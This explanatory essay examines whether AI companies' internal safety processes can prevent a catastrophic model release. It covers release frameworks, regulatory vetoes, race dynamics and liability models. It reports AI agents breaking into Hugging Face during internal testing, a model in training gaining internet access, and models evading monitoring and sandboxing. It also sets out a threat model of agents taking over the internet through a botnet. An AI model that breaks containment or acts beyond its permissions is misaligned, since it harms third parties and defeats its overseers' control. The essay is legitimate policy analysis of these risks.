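# Whether internal safety processes alone can prevent the release of a catastrophically dangerous AI model, and the record of past releases

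## How a company decides to release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is built. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one for dangerous abilities and then decide for themselves whether it is safe enough to release. They do this under a safety framework, a set of published rules that sets the protections a model must have before use or release, based on what it can do. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025.

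Nine of the twelve documents contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections or a halt, and nine give conditions for stopping a release. Only seven state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities. Some companies have replaced their documents since METR counted.

### From a trained model to a launch

OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail than most companies, chiefly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company was rewriting that document in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still includes the same committees.

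When training ends, nobody fully knows what the model can do. OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. In biology, the tests cover five stages of making and releasing a weapon, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Staff run the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI still treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which may involve attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or tests by outside evaluators.

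The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group compares the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new way to cause severe harm that has no ready precedent.

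Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model called Astra. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. For more than three weeks, the company's decision-makers had to act without knowing whether Astra met the threshold. OpenAI says it generally treats a model in such cases as if it does.

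Staff next choose safeguards, the measures that reduce the danger of a model with a given ability. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a protection, and decide how to measure whether the protection works. They can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access to vetted customers. They separately consider the risk that the model is misaligned and causes harm on its own, which they can reduce by restricting its permissions and watching its actions. A Safeguards Report describes these decisions and includes an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level.

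The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's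 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, treats this as a special case. At both companies, then, executives who are also responsible for the business ordinarily make the decision.

At launch the company publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For major launches OpenAI promises to include the scope of testing, the results in each area it tracks and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise this information. Most outsiders therefore first see the evidence after the company has decided to release the model.

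After launch, automated classifiers flag suspicious use and staff investigate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also commits the company to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes more frequent checks for a hypothetical developer. Staff run light tests each time effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) doubles, and again before a model gets new tools or new teams get the model. A full assessment takes place before launch.

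### How far a company can take a release back

A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until someone completes specified checks and approves it. A model goes through several gates, and the last is general release. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use a model before, or without, releasing it to customers. A model deployed this way is the easiest kind to switch off. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November account. But employees can also connect such a model to the internet, the company's code and its internal systems, and switching it off doesn't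 undo what it has already done there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach as a reason for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues for an even earlier check: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

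In a limited release, a company gives selected customers or testers access to a model. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it had designed for finding security flaws and exploiting them, and it planned wider access within weeks, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model had helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The company can close a customer's account, but it cannot recover an attack program that the customer has already copied.

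In a general release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the company's servers). The model stays on those servers, so the company can still withdraw it. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, presents this as some reassurance, arguing that small-scale misuse will probably come first, someone will notice, and the developer can "undeploy" the model before anything large happens. That argument is reasonable for misuse that builds up gradually, but weaker for the harms OpenAI chose to track. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a harm is that its effects are immediate or cannot feasibly be remedied, and withdrawing the model after a single very large event would be too late.

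The extreme case is an open-weight release, in which the company publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and keep. The company then can't close users' accounts or monitor their traffic, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new review, and says that testers should retrain the model themselves when they expect its weights to be released.

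### Catastrophic harm

Catastrophic harm means mass death, or damage of billions of dollars or more, from one incident or a linked series. Legislators and companies set different thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, uses a numerical one. According to OpenAI's compliance document, the test is whether a model materially contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" in a single incident.

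OpenAI's own framework sets a much higher bar than the Californian law. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, a sum at least a hundred times the Californian figure. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the law but fall short of the harm the framework is meant to prevent, although OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic gives no number. It refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and states that it is not adopting any statutory definition. A company can therefore report truthfully that a model poses little catastrophic risk by its own definition without settling whether the model poses such a risk under the law.

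### Three meanings of "foreseeable"

Much in these documents depends on what counts as "foreseeable." OpenAI refers to "foreseeable and material risks" in its compliance framework, and Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR reproduces, derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It is less clear who has to foresee these risks, and with what information.

Sometimes the company itself has predicted the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past its monitoring and its sandboxing (running a model in a sealed computing environment). Fifteen months later, after the Hugging Face breach, it wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI had predicted this kind of failure, though not the specific incident. If a company predicts a harm, releases the model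 anyway and the harm follows, the decision to release is at fault.

A harm can also be predictable from evidence the company held, such as test logs or a warning that a manager never passed on, even if nobody there drew the conclusion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's leaders may not have expected the later incidents, but if the allegation is right, the earlier ones may have given them reason to, depending on the dates and on who had read what. The fault would then lie in how information moved through the company.

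Another standard is what a competent outsider could have predicted, meaning someone who knows the field but has no access to the company's files. METR's example framework comes close to this standard, covering risks that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm". Judging a company this way is harsher when its whole staff missed a risk that outsiders could see, and more lenient when the decisive test results were never shared outside the company.

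### What "alone" excludes

The question is whether internal processes can prevent a catastrophic release without legislation, the courts, agreements between companies, or outside evaluators with stop authority. Stop authority is the power to prevent a release, rather than only to advise, warn or publish.

A release process is still internal if outsiders only advise. More than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024), but company leaders made the final decision. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are less clearly internal. The four organisations get what OpenAI calls "deep access" to models and systems inside its labs, and public reports are to follow. ITPro mentions no right to block a launch. However, OpenAI linked the agreements to an accord it had signed at the White House, so outside pressure had already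 shaped what looks like a voluntary internal measure.

An agreement between companies would also affect the decision by reducing the disadvantage to a company that acts cautiously. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds, each of which developers would pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, as РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. So far this is only a proposal.

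A company that holds back a model in late 2026 does so with a lawsuit in progress and assessors on site, so it is hard to credit the decision to its internal process alone.

### Why a record without a catastrophe is weak evidence

Companies have released many models without a catastrophe, but this record is weak evidence that their safety processes work. Suppose that every release carries the same chance $p$ of a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ releases without one is then $(1-p)^n$. Even if $p$ were 5.8%, a series of 50 releases would pass without a catastrophe one time in twenty. After $n$ clean releases, the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 clean releases to show from the record alone that the risk per release is below one in a thousand.

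Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per release and a careless one has a 2% risk, twenty times as high. The careful company has a 97% chance of getting through 30 releases without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 55% chance. An observer who began with no idea which company was which, and then saw 30 clean releases from one of them, should put the chance that it is the careful one at only 64%.

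The assumption of a constant $p$ is also too optimistic, because the models keep changing. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If so, the clean record up to that date reflects the models' limited capabilities, and the safeguards had hardly been tested. Only releases since then can provide much evidence about the safeguards, and there are far fewer of them. OpenAI partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but new ones may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

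Near misses are useful evidence because they happen often enough to study. According to IT之家, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access on 20 September 2026 through a misconfigured part of the network, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An investigator can learn more about containment from that failure than from many uneventful launches. It is harder to say how much the failure reveals about the chance of a catastrophe, because that depends on how many other protections would also have had to fail.

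## Three views on whether internal processes are enough

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks a company should test a frontier model before releasing it. They disagree about who else, if anyone, should be able to stop a release. Some would leave the decision with the company. Others want companies to keep running their own checks but would let a government overrule them. A third group thinks neither arrangement can work while rival companies or countries keep building, and wants a limit that covers everyone.

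### Leaving the decision to the companies

Probably the best reason to leave the decision with a company is that it knows far more about its own model than outsiders do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes this argument fairly in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though he no longer accepts its conclusion. He the cites the idea, which he calls Hayekian after the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, so their rules can be burdensome without being effective. He adds the Collingridge dilemma, that people struggle to predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day produce biological weapons, but it did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have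 created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws that made companies disclose their procedures and tests, such as California's SB 53.

Companies may also learn faster if they can experiment. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early safety commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version released partly to find its flaws. He thought research on the risks could easily take decades to mature, and that regulation, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived if it came too early. He still wanted governments to encourage companies to develop their practices quickly and keep revising them.

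Events since then support his point about speed. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and by October the company had agreed to an assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. American legislation largely stalled over the same period, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But a company can also loosen its rules that quickly.

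Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. Amodei calls one of them the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports one public example of such copying: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised access for evaluators on the same day Amodei did. A defender of self-management can add that customers and investors would desert a company whose model caused a disaster. But recruits and customers can reward only the practices they can see, and they can see very little before a release.

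The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic intervention for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its largest effects to take decades, with people and organisations staying in control. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They think drastic measures meant for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Their argument implies that a company's release process matters less, because society has time and other defences after a release, but not that any company's process is adequate. However, they present their forecast as the median outcome, which is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because that risk comes from unlikely outcomes.

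President Trump's case for light rules is mainly about China. He has argued that strict regulation could slow American progress and let China close the gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and he has played down wider worries about AI. His argument about the harm of regulation could be true even if companies' checks before release were poor. His administration has not left the companies entirely alone, however. In his June essay, Amodei welcomes an executive order by Trump as a step towards a greater government role, and in September the administration asked for voluntary commitments in the White House Accord.

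Some critics think the regulator would be the weak point. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut out newcomers. In June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance.

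Anthropic's June proposal partly meets this objection. Its duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Startups dispute that such thresholds spare them, according to an analysis in Lawfare. But Le Pogam's "none" is too strong, because Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism and for a defined administrative process.

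### Giving someone outside a veto

Amodei now wants binding regulation because he thinks the risks have become clear enough to write rules for. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which led him to conclude that frontier models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks next, perhaps followed soon by models that cause serious harm on their own.

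He models his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it, but only on those four grounds. The Decoder reports that the companies covered would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator.

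The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an inspector knows what an airliner is for and what counts as a failure, while nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Also, a plane that never enters service can't harm airline passengers, but a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a veto on release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

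By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well as submit to tests. In January he had still thought a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he believed had drastically sped up progress since the summer.

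The other was the Hugging Face breach. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Harm on that scale would meet even OpenAI's demanding definition of severe harm. If he is right about the timing, such an attack could become possible between March and September 2027. He also warned other companies not to treat the breach as OpenAI's problem alone, since Anthropic had experienced similar, less severe incidents.

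Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. He does not give them the authority to stop a dangerous model, so an evaluator who found one would still need someone else to act.

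On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. As Stanton and InfoCom describe them, they amount to this:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
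3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. The government can stop training or deployment when a model passes certain capability thresholds and its protections have not improved to match.

The extension to training and internal deployment matters most here. In June Amodei proposed a veto over deployment, and by November he wanted the government to be able to step in before a model was finished. He would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

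Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each new model can speed up work on its successor, so without a gap the cycle could accelerate before anyone had studied the latest model properly. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the effect already seems large.

It is less clear that waiting would slow AI development much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, both well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. The delays are short because researchers in the model keep working with the best AI they already have, which is only slightly behind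 the new one. The forecast depends on assumptions about a process nobody has observed, and the two figures cover only the waiting period, so the thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle might add more time. Even so, the wait seems more useful for examining each new model than for slowing the whole industry.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, with safety work exempt. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. He calls the 14-day wait experimental and says it may grow. He believes the danger is serious, and the company has also delayed training its next model, yet even Anthropic does much less alone than he would ask of the whole industry.

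"No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. This reason has little to do with whether Anthropic is careful. Suppose, as an invented example, that five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a sixth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 24%. It would fall only to 20% if the five careful companies eliminated their own risk entirely, but to about 6% if the sixth became as careful as the others. A rule that forces the worst company up to the ordinary standard can therefore do more good than further improvements at the best ones.

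Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has not explained what would give the tests and audits any force. The leading companies already test their models, and he doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another of its own, which he takes as a sign that a company will write a separate document for the regulator if it needs to. He still supports independent audits and agrees that liability is not enough by itself. His objection is a good reason to judge a proposed veto by its details, such as who decides that a report is inadequate and what then happens to the model.

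### Limiting every developer at once

Even a well-designed American veto would not apply to developers in China. Some people therefore consider the discussion of release gates secondary. They think a company's caution achieves little as long as someone else will build the same thing.

Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" (quoted in Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). As they see it, less conscientious people will take the companies' place if they stop, but the companies may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

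Benton's description contains two separate claims. The first is that a company loses its position if it holds back. Whether it does depends on how far a delay would set it back. The second is that holding back does not protect the public, because a rival builds the dangerous model anyway. This second claim would apply even to a company with perfect safety checks and no interest in profit, because its internal processes could prevent only the catastrophes that its own models would have caused.

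Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Coxon said AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Associated Press, he left because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. His complaint as reported is about how the companies behave, so someone who agreed with it might still be satisfied with a strong regulator. Benton's trap is a harder problem because it would affect responsible companies too.

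Employees also pressed for change in a less drastic way, through an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei links to the letter where he states the goal of his September essay. He uses its title to mean a balanced rate of progress and says it does not mean a halt to training. He accepts much of the argument for a collective limit. His plan starts with the evaluators. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and the third step would extend coordination to authoritarian states.

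American companies may not be free to make such an agreement by themselves because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, so Amodei suggests that the government could issue waivers. According to The Indian Express, he would start small with China by seeking a ban on AI help for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, and perhaps later seek a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because each side would find it extremely hard to verify that the other had stopped.

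In the meantime he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that American companies can be careful without losing their lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. A lead that short makes it harder to regulate one country first and negotiate with the others later. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day waiting period would cause about four months of delay in all, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead, assuming that Chinese developers did not slow down as well.

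Others think that even a slower race is far too dangerous. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Casar argues that nobody should build AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The bill would address Amodei's worry about a single defecting company, at least inside the United States. But a domestic ban, like a domestic veto, would leave developers abroad free to continue unless their governments did the same.

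Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country joined the halt, so Mowshowitz repeats a question from the writer Scott Alexander and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz suspects he would still refuse. Amodei's position would then rest on the benefits and on his confidence that AI can be safe, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in the essay.

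The choice between pacing and a ban depends mostly on what people could do with extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he expects another year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down is enough. But if nobody can learn to control a superintelligent system, a few more years would only postpone the problem, and Casar's permanent ban makes more sense.

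Trump starts from much the same premise as Benton, that rivals will carry on whatever one side does, and concludes that the United States shouldn't slow down. People who accept this premise will want to go faster if they think the main danger is a Chinese lead, but will want an agreement that covers both countries if they think the main danger is the models themselves.

### Where the disagreements lie

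Whether internal processes are enough depends heavily on what the market rewards. Amodei admits that commercial competition pushes companies towards carelessness, but he believes that rivals also copy good practices. Altman's promise about evaluators is some evidence for this, although a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by holding back a finished model. A rival copying a long delay would be stronger evidence. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models in roughly the six weeks before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Those releases show how busy the competition was, though not that Google was careless.

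People also disagree about whether a company will follow its own release rules when doing so becomes expensive. A strict rule is easy to write while no model is close to breaking it. It is harder to follow when a model fails a check shortly before launch and a competitor is about to release something similar. People who would leave the decision to companies have to believe that executives will usually wait. The argument for a veto requires only that even honest executives, when they are tired and have a great deal of money at stake, will sometimes persuade themselves that the evidence is good enough.

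All of these approaches depend on someone recognising the danger in time. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but that promise works only if the company notices the danger, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume that it would. A regulator's testers would also have to find the dangerous ability. Casar's ban would require someone to decide which systems are too powerful to control, ideally before they are built.

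An embedded evaluator may be the first to see a problem, but under Amodei's plan only a government could overrule the company. Officials could misuse that power to punish a company they dislike or delay a useful model for no good reason. To prevent this, Amodei would limit the grounds for a veto and make officials follow a set procedure. Le Pogam would presumably reply that officials can get around a procedure, and it is hard to judge which of them is right before anyone has written the rules.

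Finally, it is uncertain whether outsiders would make better decisions than the company, but as a second check they may not need to. If a company fails to stop one dangerous model in ten, a less expert regulator fails to stop one in five, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous model in 50 gets past both. The regulator improves the result despite being worse at the job, though it also wrongly blocks some safe models. But if it relies on the company's own test results, it may miss every dangerous model that the company misses. In that case, one in ten would still get through, and the second check would only add delay.

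## What a company gains and loses by holding a model back

Holding back a finished model costs a company money almost at once. Developers earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profits shrink, as the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was objecting to government limits on access, but a voluntary delay would use up the same months. Before Anthropic went public in November, its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

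Waiting lowers the chance of a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened anyway, and most of that benefit goes to people outside the company. Economists and philosophers have given several reasons why companies might therefore release too soon. A company can't pay for the damage from a very large disaster, it may fear that a rival will overtake it, and even a well-intentioned company can misjudge a model.

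### A disaster bigger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, examines people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he has no more financial reason to avoid that accident than to avoid one that does $30,000 of damage. Firms in this position take up dangerous activities that they should leave alone, and they take too little care over them.

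In Shavell's model, $x$ is the cost of the care a firm takes, $p(x)$ is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, $L$ is the harm an accident does, and $y$ is the firm's assets. The best $x$ for society minimises $x + p(x)L$, but a risk-neutral firm that is liable for every accident and can't pay more than $y$ will minimise $x + p(x)y$ instead. One more unit of care is worth its cost to society if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than $1/L$, but it is worth it to the firm only if it lowers the probability by more than $1/y$. That is a much larger reduction when $y$ is small, and a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

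In an example with invented figures, a delay costs a company $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 0.10% to 0.05%. Society gains $5 billion in expectation, which is 0.05% of $10 trillion. But a company that can lose at most $1 trillion gains only $0.5 billion, so it releases the model. The company would gain from waiting only if it had more than $4 trillion to lose.

The $1 trillion limit is realistic for a large AI company. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its owners could lose that much in a catastrophe, but the victims would probably collect far less, because the company's shares would then be worth very little.

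The example leaves out the people who would have used the model during the delay. If they lost more than $3 billion of benefit, waiting would no longer be worth it for society. But some of the company's lost $2 billion would go to its rivals as extra sales, so the delay might cost society less than it appears to.

The assumption that managers think only about the firm's money is more doubtful. They could be among the victims, and some of them care about strangers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In the example, the company can't pay for $9 trillion of the harm, but it would choose the delay if it treated each dollar of that as a loss of about 34 cents to itself. It is uncertain whether shareholders will tolerate even that much concern for others, and Anthropic has had public shareholders only since November.

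The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so taking care removes all of its expected liability. If a court would treat the delay as proper care, waiting saves the company 0.10% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, instead of $0.5 billion. That still isn't enough to make it wait, but a company with more than $2 trillion at stake would, compared with $4 trillion under strict liability. Shavell proves that, in general, firms start to take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. A negligence rule would be hard to apply to AI because a court would have to decide what proper care was, and companies have mostly written the standards themselves.

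### A race to build first

The firm Shavell describes has no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, where each can speed up by taking fewer precautions.

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival builds a working AI. The number $e$ measures enmity between teams. When it is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, capability affects who wins much more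 than reducing safety does.

The result is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others are doing. Take the simplest case, in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

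$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least as large as $en$, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of a disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
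|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of $\mu$ and are not forecasts, but their pattern is informative. Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every column, and less enmity makes it safer. More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team far ahead can therefore be careful, while one barely ahead has to cut precautions until the second team no longer thinks it worthwhile to compete.

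There are exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5 in the table, the race is less dangerous when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With $\mu = 5$ and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

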